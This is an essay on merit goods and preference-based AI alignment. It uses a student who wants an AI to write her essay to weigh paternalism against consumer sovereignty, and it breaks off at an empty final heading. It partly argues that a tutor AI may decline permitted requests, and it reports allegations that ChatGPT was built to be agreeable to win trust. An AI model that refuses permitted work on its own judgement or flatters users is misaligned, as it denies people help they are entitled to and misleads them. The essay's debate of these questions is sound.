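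A preferentist can reply that more comparisons would eventually separate them. But someone has to choose which comparisons to ask about from an endless number of possible ones. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of integrity. A researcher might test whether a person values integrity by asking her to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but would already need to understand integrity to think of that question. This is a good argument for having some theory of values when collecting preferences, though it could be a rough theory that the answers help correct.

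Another objection concerns values that people cannot weigh against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to emigrate, and it probably wouldn't. London and Heidari's model also allows finished essays and guidance to be incomparable in this way. Single scores for each option cannot represent this, because any two scores imply either a preference or indifference.

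Some experimental evidence suggests that such gaps exist. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two decision-making experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. Incomplete preferences would explain those choices, but carelessness could too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose to model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates her options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. They accept that a single reward is good enough for narrow tasks in which people readily make trade-offs, such as solving maths homework. Homework is an odd example, because it is a narrow task only if the pupil wants just the answers and not, for instance, to learn.

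### Norms for a tutor

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to follow the norms of its social role rather than preferences, and they want the people it affects to agree on those norms. They think developers already do something like this without saying so. Developers usually ask raters how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is harmful, not which answer would improve the raters' own lives, so the raters' comparisons are evidence about a standard for good assistance.

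Roles matter because a standard that suits one may not suit another. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus on accurate diagnosis. A system trained on their pooled preferences could lose that difference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest some norms for a general-purpose assistant. It shouldn't presume to know what a person wants. It should recognise that some choices are hard, and help her make them without claiming to know the best answer. It should also recognise that her values can take priority over her immediate request, and respect other people's interests.

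A university's writing tutor would need more specific norms. Its students and teachers might agree that the tutor should:

- ask what a student has already tried before offering help
- comment on her drafts, but write nothing that she will hand in for a mark
- say openly what it will not do, so that she can plan around it
- adjust its help for a student who has dyslexia or works nights.

Each party has a reason to accept these norms. Students get help that is still useful after the essay is due, teachers can trust the essays they mark, and nobody has to compete with classmates' AI-written work. If the student asks this tutor for a finished essay on Sunday night, it should decline and offer to go through her outline. A general assistant might instead ask whether she wants to learn to write the essay, and write it for her if she says no.

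Role norms can thus include a merit good. A tutor that wrote essays on request would be a bad tutor, however highly its students rated it, just as a driving instructor who did all the driving would be a bad instructor. These norms resemble Musgrave's community values but apply to the student only while she is using the tutor. Any obligation the nursing student has to write would come from her university's rules, not the tutor's norms.

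### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment*, published in December 2025, extends the argument from AI systems to the institutions around them. Edelman and colleagues worry that people's values get lost when institutions try to act on them. In education, political pressure focuses schools on standardised test scores. Parents and voters then compare schools by those scores, and nobody states the shared aim of producing creative or well-rounded citizens. Something similar could happen to a student who wants to become a writer if the company behind her AI assistant measures its success by how often she comes back.

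Their remedy is *thick models of value*, structured representations that limit what can count as a value or norm without prescribing which ones people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains how people put sentences together but not what they say. A model might require that a value matter for its own sake, or that people live by it or use it to justify what they do. It might also require a value to be useful from many points of view, as honesty is, or to improve on an earlier value by correcting a mistake in it. Edelman and colleagues count London and Heidari's capability model as an example of the approach.

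They also object to writing values down as plain text. Suppose a developer instructs a system to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving her the answers would help her pass, refusing would help her learn, and explaining the concepts would help somewhat with both. The instruction doesn't specify which response counts as helpful, so the system may behave inconsistently from case to case.

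This is a fair criticism of a two-word principle. It is less convincing against the long documents that developers now write, such as Anthropic's, which explains when relying on the assistant is acceptable. Thick models also use text, but they add a fixed format that makes it easier to check what a value means and where it came from.

### How a moral graph works

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, put the idea into practice. They define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with a close friend needs one that is open, but only her criterion that it allow an intimate conversation counts as a value.

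They tried their method on 500 people who matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion. In another, a parent's ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework. The third is a request to describe the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6.

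GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If she answered with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan protected, when she had faced a similar choice, or what somebody she admired would pay attention to. It used her answers to write a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. She could edit the card until she was satisfied. Ninety-seven percent of participants ended up with a card.

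The next stage compared the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else. For example, someone who values "giving people what they ask for" might come to value "leaving people able to do it themselves", because she realises that this is what she had meant by helping.

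For each pair of values, GPT-4 wrote a story about a person who moved from one to the other. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

They ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. Each value passes part of its score along its arrows, so support for one value also raises the score of any value that people consider wiser. Suppose one arrow runs from "meet the deadline" to "understand the argument", and another runs from "understand the argument" to "write unaided". With PageRank's usual settings, the three values score about 18%, 34% and 47%. "Write unaided" comes first even if only ten people judged the second pair and sixty judged the first. In a simple count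 of votes, "understand the argument" would probably have won.

After the process, 89.1% of participants felt that it had represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought theirs was fairly placed. Participants also agreed that it is wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of viewpoints. This is rather like favouring guidance over a finished essay.

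Similar samples of people who voted on statements online, as in Anthropic's 2023 exercise, rated that process lower. So people do seem to like this method, but their feeling that a 15-minute exercise was fair does not show that the winning values are wise.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested that separately by looking for signs of expertise. They found 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. "Informed autonomy" was the most common value, appearing in 22% of them. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more comparisons came in, though it slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. That is encouraging, but 22% of 60 is about 13 conversations, all on one topic.

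To train a model on the graph, a developer could have raters or an AI judge score each answer against the winning value for its context. The developer could also generate an answer for each value, rank the answers by their values' positions in the graph, and fit a reward model to the resulting pairs. Klingefjord and colleagues did not test either method in their paper. They did prompt an ordinary GPT-4 to look up suitable cards, and they show a conversation in which it advises a parent whose child will not take his medication. In 2024 they were also training a model on a larger graph, and hoped to learn whether users would prefer it. By December 2025 all three had helped write *Full-Stack Alignment*, which describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

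### Whether judgements of wisdom escape preferences

A judgement that one value is wiser than another is a comparison, so a developer can train on it. Suppose 70% of participants think that leaving people able to write is wiser than giving them what they ask for. A Bradley-Terry model would turn that into a score difference of 0.85, the same size as in the students' comparisons but now in favour of guidance.

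However, the figure comes from a different question. Participants compare reasons for an answer instead of the answers themselves, and they judge a change in somebody else's life, so their own deadlines don't affect their judgment. A preferentist could welcome this as a good way to find out people's informed or second-order preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reply that these judgements are evidence about a standard, not the standard itself. A juror who votes to convict, for example, isn't saying that she would enjoy a conviction. On this reading, most people could be wrong about what is wise even if they knew all the facts, so a developer should look for other evidence, such as how students write a year later. The graph elicits better comparisons, but it can only check people's judgements against more judgements.

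The size of the improvement depends partly on GPT-4, which chooses which values to pair and writes stories designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may just be agreeing with a persuasive story, and Klingefjord and colleagues say that more work is needed to learn how far a story can sway people. One test would be to tell an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction. The graph contained only one small cycle, a loop of arrows that leads from a value back to itself. That is reassuring mainly if GPT-4 often told stories in both directions, because people who agreed with every story would then have created many cycles.

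The definition of a value also creates a difficulty for merit goods. A student may want to write well so that she can pass her exams, get a job and complain effectively to her landlord. The interviewer is supposed to set aside such instrumental reasons, yet they make up much of the case for schooling. The interviewer could ask what the exams and the job are for, and might arrive at something like independence. The card would then read "independence", and someone would still have to work out that independence requires being able to write.

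### People with little bargaining power

Agreed norms raise a different problem, because agreements tend to favour people who can manage without one. In John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory, if the parties can divide the benefits freely, each gets what it would have had without an agreement, plus an equal share of the gain from agreeing.

Suppose an agreement on a writing tutor is worth 10 in total to a company and a group of students. Without it, the company could make 6 elsewhere and the students would have nothing. The gain is 4, and if they split it equally, the company gets 8 and the students get 2. If the students had an alternative worth 3, the gain would be 1 and they would get 3.5. If learning to write adequately takes a benefit of 3, the agreement gives the students enough only in the second case, where their alternative would already have given them enough.

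Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are aware of this and ask for more than mutual benefit. They favour agreements that each person could accept as fair, on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. The student who works night shifts could reasonably reject norms that left her unable to write, even if she had nothing to bargain with. This would protect her only because whoever applies the test thinks being unable to write is a more serious loss than a lower profit. The test therefore relies on a judgement about which capabilities matter.

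They also suggest giving more weight to the people a system affects most, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That could help a minority of students who are harmed by getting finished essays. It would do less for people who object to little because they have learned to expect little.

Participation is a further obstacle. Li warns that deliberative methods could widen the gap between people who can take part and people who cannot, and cites evidence that well-resourced groups may dominate. The night-shift student is unlikely to attend a consultation on a Tuesday afternoon. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems could follow norms people *would* agree on, which would not require her to attend, but somebody would have to guess what she would agree to.

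Sometimes the parties may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think little is lost if each party then runs its own system, aligned with its own goals, as long as the system has little effect on outsiders. But a school that cannot afford its own system would lose out. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that their method cannot resolve conflicts that are basically about power, and they suggest separate personalised models or a vote. Neither would do much for people who are poor or outnumbered.

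Still, people without bargaining power sometimes benefit from other people's norms. The ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework had no say in the moral graph, just as children had no vote on compulsory schooling. Adults agreed on schooling partly because they cared what became of children, but they may not care as much about what becomes of a student on night shifts.

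## The view that AI should not overrule what people want

Adults make a ten-year-old go to school because he can't yet judge what schooling will do for him. But the nursing student is an adult who has thought about her essay and doesn't want to write it, and some people think an AI system should accept her decision. They may agree that writing is valuable, but they don't want developers to give a system an objective that can count against what she decides. Economists worked out most of the arguments long before AI assistants existed, in disputes over what governments should provide.

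### Consumer sovereignty

Critics of merit goods have long suspected that the idea lets officials impose their own tastes. Pazner's formula has a separate term for schooling, but a minister who loves opera could use that term for opera performances. Taxpayers who prefer football would then pay for opera, and the minister could sincerely believe that this was for their own good.

Economists often make the point by comparing help in kind with cash. Suppose a university spends £50 per student on writing guidance. If it gave each student the £50 instead, those who wanted guidance could buy it at the same price, and the others could buy something they valued more. No student would be worse off by her own standards. The university therefore needs some other reason to provide guidance, and critics suspect that reason will be its staff's own tastes.

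This argument rests on the principle of consumer sovereignty. The economist Robert Sugden reads the principle more literally than economists who treat it as a rule for judging social welfare. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he writes that a sovereign says what she wants and her subjects obey. She does not report her preferences to an observer who then decides how much weight to give them. Producers in a market likewise gain by supplying whatever consumers will pay for, whether the consumers' reasons are "good, bad or non-existent". By this standard, even Russell's assistant does not treat the student as sovereign, because it treats her request as evidence about what she wants from her whole life.

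### Sugden's opportunity criterion

The usual defence of markets is that they satisfy people's preferences, which assumes that those preferences are stable and consistent. Experiments have cast doubt on that assumption, and Sugden wanted a defence that did not need it. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), he proposed judging economic arrangements by each person's opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences she wants to act on when she chooses. In his model, rational traders compete for profits by dealing with consumers whose preferences need not be coherent. The model's equilibrium satisfies the criterion, which roughly means that people can get anything they are willing to pay the cost of supplying. Godden's review of Sugden's later book, *The Community of Advantage*, quotes the underlying idea that for each citizen "more opportunity for that person is better than less".

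Suppose the student wants guidance at ten on Sunday morning and a finished essay at eleven that night. Unlike a preferentist, Sugden doesn't have to work out which of these reflects what she really wants, because on his account a person regards the preferences she will act on in future as her own, even if she can't predict them and wouldn't approve of them now. An assistant that offers both kinds of help all day gives her what she wants both times.

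The criterion doesn't require counting options, and counting caused the problem for Pattanaik and Xu. A menu of guidance and finished essays offers more than guidance alone because it contains everything on the smaller menu and something else. But the criterion can't rank an assistant that offers only essays against one that offers only guidance.

It also does little for a student who gradually loses the ability to write by accepting finished essays from an AI. Sugden's ideal "responsible agent" would not complain in her place, because the choices were her own. Sugden has since conceded that he was perhaps wrong to present this ideal so uncritically and to link it to a criterion meant for everyone.

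Christian Schubert, whose criticism prompted that concession, thinks institutions should give people opportunities to learn new preferences, not just to satisfy the ones they have. Sugden replies that most people would rather do their weekly shopping at a well-stocked supermarket than at a shop selling only a few strange products they have never tried. That is true of groceries, but students enroll at university partly to acquire interests and abilities they don't have yet. *Taking psychology seriously* also calls the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. It draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel competent as well as free.

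### The rational self beneath the mistakes

Preferentists want to correct the student's mistakes before acting on her preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that such corrections often assume a consistent, rational self inside each person, whose preferences an observer could recover by removing the effects of ordinary psychology. They know of no psychological evidence for such a self.

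One of their examples is a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug first were willing to sell it for a median of $7.12. The difference in framing hardly seems a good reason to more than double the price, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that this doesn't settle which is better. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, and Joe has no hidden preference to discover.

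The student could be in the same position. She might know the odds of an oral exam and how much she would enjoy a free evening, but be unable to say which matters more, and so press whichever button the developer has put first. Better reasoning would not reveal which button she "really" prefers.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Telling the student the true odds of passing an exam corrects a similar mistake. Their argument is about the choices that remain once such mistakes are corrected.

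In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends correcting preferences without assuming a hidden self. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An adviser could look for incoherence in the student's preferences without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her. This answers the psychological complaint, but there may be several ways to make her preferences coherent. The statistician Leonard Savage once found that his choices between gambles violated his own axioms, so he reconsidered and reversed one of the choices. Infante and colleagues see no reason to suppose that this was the only correct way to restore consistency.

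They do allow economists to tidy up inconsistent choices to fit a model, as long as nobody claims to have found what people truly want. A reward model does much the same when it fits one consistent set of scores to comparisons that may conflict. By their argument, a developer could still use the scores but should not tell the student that they reveal her true preferences.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

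A more formal argument against merit goods comes from two Harvard scholars. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, consider any objective that gives every complete description of the world a number. The Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, holds that if everybody strictly prefers one outcome to another, it is better. Kaplow and Shavell prove that an objective must sometimes violate this principle if it gives weight to anything besides people's utilities. They assume that the objective is continuous in at least one good, so that a tiny change in the amount of that good never makes the objective jump. With money as the good, and assuming that everyone wants more of it, the proof is short:

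1. If the objective F depends on something besides utilities, there must be two outcomes, x and y, that give every person the same utility but have F(x) > F(y).
2. Add a little money for each person to y, and call the result y⁺. Everyone now prefers y⁺ to y, and therefore also to x.
3. Because F is continuous, a small enough gift changes F by less than the gap between x and y, so F(x) > F(y⁺).
4. F therefore ranks x above y⁺, although everyone prefers y⁺.

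Suppose a finished essay is worth 10 points to the student, guidance is worth 6, and each £10 is worth 1. Guidance plus £40 is therefore worth as much to her as the essay. Her teacher is the only other person affected and has 10 points whichever she gets. The developer's objective is the sum of their points, plus 2 points if the student gets guidance.

| Outcome | Student | Teacher | Bonus | Objective |
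|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: guidance and £40 for the student | 10 | 10 | 2 | 22 |
| y: finished essay | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| y⁺: finished essay and £5 for each of them | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 21 |

Both of them prefer y⁺ to x, but the objective ranks x higher. A smaller bonus doesn't remove the problem. With a bonus of 0.1, the same thing happens for a gift of 20p each. Continuity rules out using guidance only to break exact ties, and someone who thinks writing is important would want it to count for more than that.

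The theorem applies to capabilities too, as Kaplow and Shavell (2004) point out in a reply to critics. Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang had objected that the theorem concerns one society at a time. They argued that two societies could each consider only their members' utilities but combine them differently, for reasons unrelated to utility. Kaplow and Shavell accept this but think it irrelevant, because the principles they are attacking apply within a society. Merit-good principles also apply within a society. A country that prizes literature might give some citizens' utilities more weight than its neighbour does, but it could not give writing any weight of its own.

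One way to resist the theorem is to ask what the utilities measure. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose views Infante and colleagues discuss, holds that satisfying someone's preferences does not constitute well-being, even if the preferences are informed and rational. Preferences are usually good evidence of well-being, because people tend to choose what they believe will benefit them. If the utilities represent preferences, going against them need not harm anyone's well-being. If they represent well-being, learning to write may already raise the student's utility, in which case the developer doesn't need a separate bonus.

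A critic can also accept the conflict with Pareto where preferences are mistaken. Suppose a whole class prefers finished essays to guidance because nobody knows about next year's oral exam. An objective that favours guidance goes against every student's preference, but they may be grateful when the exam comes. This reply is much weaker when people know the facts. If everyone in a community knowingly prefers the finished essay, it is hard to see in what sense the community still values writing, which creates some difficulty for Musgrave's idea of community values.

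The theorem and Sugden's criterion both give reasons against overruling the student, but they are hard to combine. Kaplow and Shavell assume that each person has a utility that ranks the outcomes. If the student ranks guidance first in the morning and the finished essay first at night, someone has to choose which ranking to use before the proof can begin, and Sugden denies that either has to be the true one. Sugden also values opportunity apart from utility, which Kaplow and Shavell's theorem rules out.

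### When the paternalist is an AI system

A teacher who insists that her pupils write their own essays is paternalistic, and few people mind. The same rule in a widely used AI assistant affects far more people. If the rule is right for 95% of students, a teacher with 30 pupils would be wrong about one or two and would probably notice, while an assistant used by 100 million students would be wrong about 5 million.

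Teachers also make different mistakes, so a student whom one teacher misjudges may do well with the next. A single model would make the same mistake in every subject, and probably with the same kinds of student, such as those who work nights. If every student used it, nobody could compare their progress with that of students under another rule.

These are good reasons for variety and caution, but they don't show that an assistant should do whatever people ask. An assistant that wrote essays on request for 100 million students would also have a large and uniform effect. A developer who leaves learning out of the objective still influences how much people learn.

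Developers also have their own interests, which don't all favour paternalism. A company that earns money when people return has reason to give them what they ask for, and one that fears lawsuits has reason to refuse. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. They alleged, among other things, that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust. An outsider who sees an assistant refuse or comply usually can't tell whether the developer was thinking of the user's good or its own.

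Voters can remove a government that makes schooling compulsory, and Musgrave thought merit goods needed the public's support. Users have no comparable power over a developer. They can switch assistants, which protects them from unwanted guidance but makes the guidance less effective, since a student who wants an essay written will look for an assistant that will write it. A university that sets up its own AI tutor has a better claim to overrule a student, because she chose to enrol and can complain to people who know the course. A legislature could also require developers to support learning, and voters could then hold the legislature responsible.

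### A policy of treating adults as adults

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), says the company describes its policy internally as "Treat our adult users like adults". For example, ChatGPT does not flirt much by default, but should if an adult asks. By default it gives no instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts one. For teenagers, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. If it is unsure of a user's age, it assumes the user is under 18. Altman acknowledges that not everyone will agree with how OpenAI has resolved these conflicts, and he is open about the company having made the decision: "After talking with experts, this is what we think is best".

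The best-known test of the policy was an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* reports that Altman announced it in October 2025 for release that December, but then told staff to concentrate on the core product until the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI postponed it again in March 2026. A spokesperson said the company still believed in treating adults like adults but had work that mattered to more users, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month OpenAI put the mode on indefinite hold. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* links the decision to a move towards business products and reports that some executives and investors had worried about the mode. The mode still had no launch date in early September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção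 de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI kept the principle but did not release the feature most closely associated with it. It cited its priorities rather than any harm to adults from erotic conversations. This is only one case, and it concerns erotica rather than education, but it suggests that business priorities can determine how much freedom users get, even when a developer's principles favour more.

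Meanwhile, OpenAI did expand its protections for teenagers. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, the default for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. Constantin (2026) explains in *ChatGPT for Teens* that part of the aim is to get teenagers to study instead of collecting answers. Study Mode, which asks guiding questions, can switch on automatically at set hours. A pupil who asks for an essay during those hours should get help writing it.

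In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the journalist Mike Elgan (2026) takes the launch as proof that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to do it for adults. He thinks the reason is profit. An opponent of paternalism would answer that the same restriction can be good for a 14-year-old and insulting to a 40-year-old. A company could choose this policy for profit or out of respect for adults, so the policy is weak evidence of either motive.

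An age limit also works only if the developer can tell how old people are. Some adults complained in early 2026 that ChatGPT had classed them as teenagers, Tom's Guide reported. Tests by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, found the opposite mistake. Over a week, its testers sent 982 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning homework and puberty and sometimes saying they were 13. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, ChatGPT acknowledged those ages in its replies but did not switch the accounts to the teenage version. OpenAI's software also uses signals such as account age and patterns of use, so a week of testing may understate how well it works for real teenagers. Even so, keeping a user who says she is 13 on the adult version is a serious failure for a policy that gives her different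 rights at 18.

### Options, limits and defaults

There are several ways to promote a good that neither overrule people nor simply obey them, and that leave the final choice with the person. The capability approach includes one, because nobody has to use a capability. An assistant could always offer guidance without ever insisting on it. The drawback, according to teaching notes from Pomona College, is that a person with distorted preferences will use her freedom to act on them. (Whether hardship distorts preferences in this way is a separate dispute.) The notes suggest that education may be where societies correct such preferences, since most people accept paternalism towards children. That would justify guiding a schoolchild more firmly than a university student, but it offers little to an adult who missed out on school.

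London and Heidari favour limits that a person sets for herself, which answer the charge of paternalism more directly. Sugden is wary of enforcing such limits. The student may tell her assistant on Sunday morning not to write essays for her, but at eleven that night she is still the same person and now wants it to write one. He also observes that a market will sell people ways out of their restrictions as readily as the restrictions themselves, so if one assistant enforces the student's limit, another will write the essay.

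He accepts that some people want limits, for instance on addictive products, but regards these cases as exceptional. They may be less exceptional among students. In a 2002 study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, students on an MIT course set their own binding deadlines for three papers. Most chose at least one deadline earlier than they had to, even though they would lose marks for missing it. An assistant could compromise by letting the student lift a limit with a day's notice, so that she could change her mind but couldn't remove the limit the night before an essay is due.

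Many users will never change a setting, so the developer also has to choose a default. The lawyer Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue that this makes some paternalism unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and if customers take whatever is there, the manager can't give them what they would have chosen anyway. An assistant also has to respond in some way to "help me with my essay". It could offer guidance by default and let any adult switch permanently to finished essays, much as Altman's policy lets adults change other defaults.

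The default's effect would depend on how consistently people choose. If a student prefers the finished essay by 4 points and the effort of changing the setting takes away only 0.1, she will change it. Among people who choose this consistently, the default affects only those whose preference is weaker than 0.1 points. It has more influence on people like Joe, who go along with whatever is in front of them. But if Infante and colleagues are right, a developer can't defend the default to people like Joe as what they really want. The developer has to argue that guidance is good for them, which is a merit-good argument, though a mild one because they can reject the guidance.

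Hausman and Brynn Welch object that such nudges still take away some of a person's control over her own decisions, whereas rational persuasion doesn't. A cafeteria counter's layout comes with no explanation, but an assistant can tell the nursing student that it starts with guidance because she may have to defend her work in an oral exam, and that she can turn the guidance off. She could read that once, turn it off and get her essay.

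## Whether a reward function learned from choices can express a capability

An assistant that learned only from the nursing student's decisions would record that she took a finished essay, but not whether she could have written one herself. A system meant to respect or protect that ability has to represent it somehow, and it might fail to for two reasons. People's choices may not contain the information, in which case the developer needs different data. A reward function may also have the wrong form to represent an ability, and more data will not fix that.

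### What behaviour reveals about goals

To infer a person's goals from her behaviour, an observer also has to know how she turns goals into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner, p. It takes a reward function, R, and produces a policy, π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

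p(R) = π.

The observer sees the policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy if the observer may choose the planner freely, because some planner produces π whatever the reward is. Here are four explanations for why a student takes the finished essay every Sunday.

| What she values | How she plans |
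|---|---|
| Finished essays | Well |
| Learning to write | Impatiently, so tonight's effort outweighs next year's gain |
| Avoiding finished essays | Perversely, by picking whatever she values least |
| Nothing in particular | By habit |

Watching her for longer won't help, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. By that measure the habit explanation is very simple, because it is little more than a list of what she does. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include how impatient she is and about what, though they argue for this without proving it. They do prove that reversing both the reward and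 the planner hardly changes the length, given a reasonable programming language, so the perverse student is about as simple as the sensible one.

Yet people judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because they cannot be learned from observation alone.

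The perverse student is implausible, and a very weak assumption is enough to rule her out. The first two explanations are both believable, and the case for a merit good may depend on which is right. Two developers with exactly the same data could disagree about whether the student values learning. One who assumes that impatience is a mistake will conclude that she does, but one who agrees with Sugden that her late-night preferences are as much her own as her morning ones will not.

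### When the observer knows how impatient she is

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the observer may not be able to identify the student's reward function even if they know precisely how impatient the student is. They study people who discount the future hyperbolically, a pattern that psychologists often find. In its simplest form, a reward t steps away gets the weight 1/(1 + t), so rewards now, one step away and two steps away count for 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

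Their example is a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit at the step after that has a reward of 30. Before buying, the whole plan looks worthwhile because its value is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Someone who doesn't foresee this change of mind buys the membership and never uses it, whereas someone who does foresee it never buys one. An observer could easily conclude that the second person doesn't care about fitness, although the two people have the same rewards.

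A similar calculation shows what an observer who knows the discount weights still cannot infer. In it, two students each choose between a finished essay, worth 0, and guidance, which takes effort now and brings a benefit a term later. Both give next term half the weight of the present.

| | Effort now | Benefit next term | Value to her tonight | Value with no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | −4 | 6 | −4 + 6/2 = −1 | 2 |
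| Second student | −1 | 0 | −1 + 0/2 = −1 | −1 |

The two students will ask for finished essays equally often. An adviser who gave next term full weight would recommend guidance to the first student and the finished essay to the second, but could not tell from their behaviour which student was which. Skalse and Abate prove that when a person weighs the next step differently than the adviser would, this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment they consider, even with unlimited data.

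The proof concerns behaviour in a single environment, and a different choice can separate these two students. If a developer asks them two terms ahead whether they want guidance, effort gets the weight 1/3 and the benefit 1/4. Guidance is then worth −4/3 + 6/4 ≈ 0.17 to the first student and −1/3 to the second, so the first will tend to sign up for it. Choices made well in advance are therefore valuable evidence about merit goods, which requests made at eleven on a Sunday night don't provide. The developer still has to decide whether the advance choice or the late-night request should count.

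### What comparisons add

People's comparisons can reveal more than their behaviour does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much each kind of data would reveal about a reward function with an unlimited amount of it. Suppose people compare sequences of events of any length, and choose between them with the random errors that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Their comparisons then determine the reward of every possible event exactly. Error-free comparisons would reveal only the order of the sequences, but the rate at which people choose the worse sequence also shows how much worse it is.

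The guarantee covers only events that can occur in the setting where people make the comparisons. If a course has no oral exams, nobody compares sequences that include one. If the course later introduces oral exams, the learned reward for passing one is whatever value the algorithm happened to assign.

Someone's choices may not reveal which outcomes they value. Suppose guidance succeeds in teaching a student something half the time. If she chooses it, an observer learns something about its average value to her, but not whether she values success at 8 and failure at 0, or enjoys the sessions and values each at 4 whether or not she learns. If a better tutor raises the success rate to 90%, guidance is worth 7.2 to her in the first case and still 4 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward learned from behaviour may be essentially unconstrained when a change in the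 environment alters what an action leads to.

Comparing a successful session with an unsuccessful one would settle the question. But raters usually compare two language model answers on a screen, and they never see which answer taught anyone anything.

Collecting more of the same feedback doesn't solve this. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures what share of candidate rewards still fits people's feedback in environments with different layouts. That share depends on the layouts, not on the amount of feedback. By the same reasoning, a few comparisons from a course with an oral exam could rule out more candidate rewards than thousands from a course without one.

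Who makes the comparisons also matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that users often judge answers to requests they wrote themselves. Medical experts ask about obscure topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than most people do. A reward model that doesn't account for who is asking may then wrongly predict what a layperson asking the same question would want. Students who submit drafts for comment are probably keener on guidance than students who request whole essays, so their approval of guidance is weak evidence of what the other students would think of it.

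Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also warn about features that always occur together. If guidance in the data always takes an hour and a finished essay always takes a minute, the comparisons can't show whether students dislike guidance or the hour it takes. A developer could find out by also offering ten minutes of guidance.

### Options that nobody records

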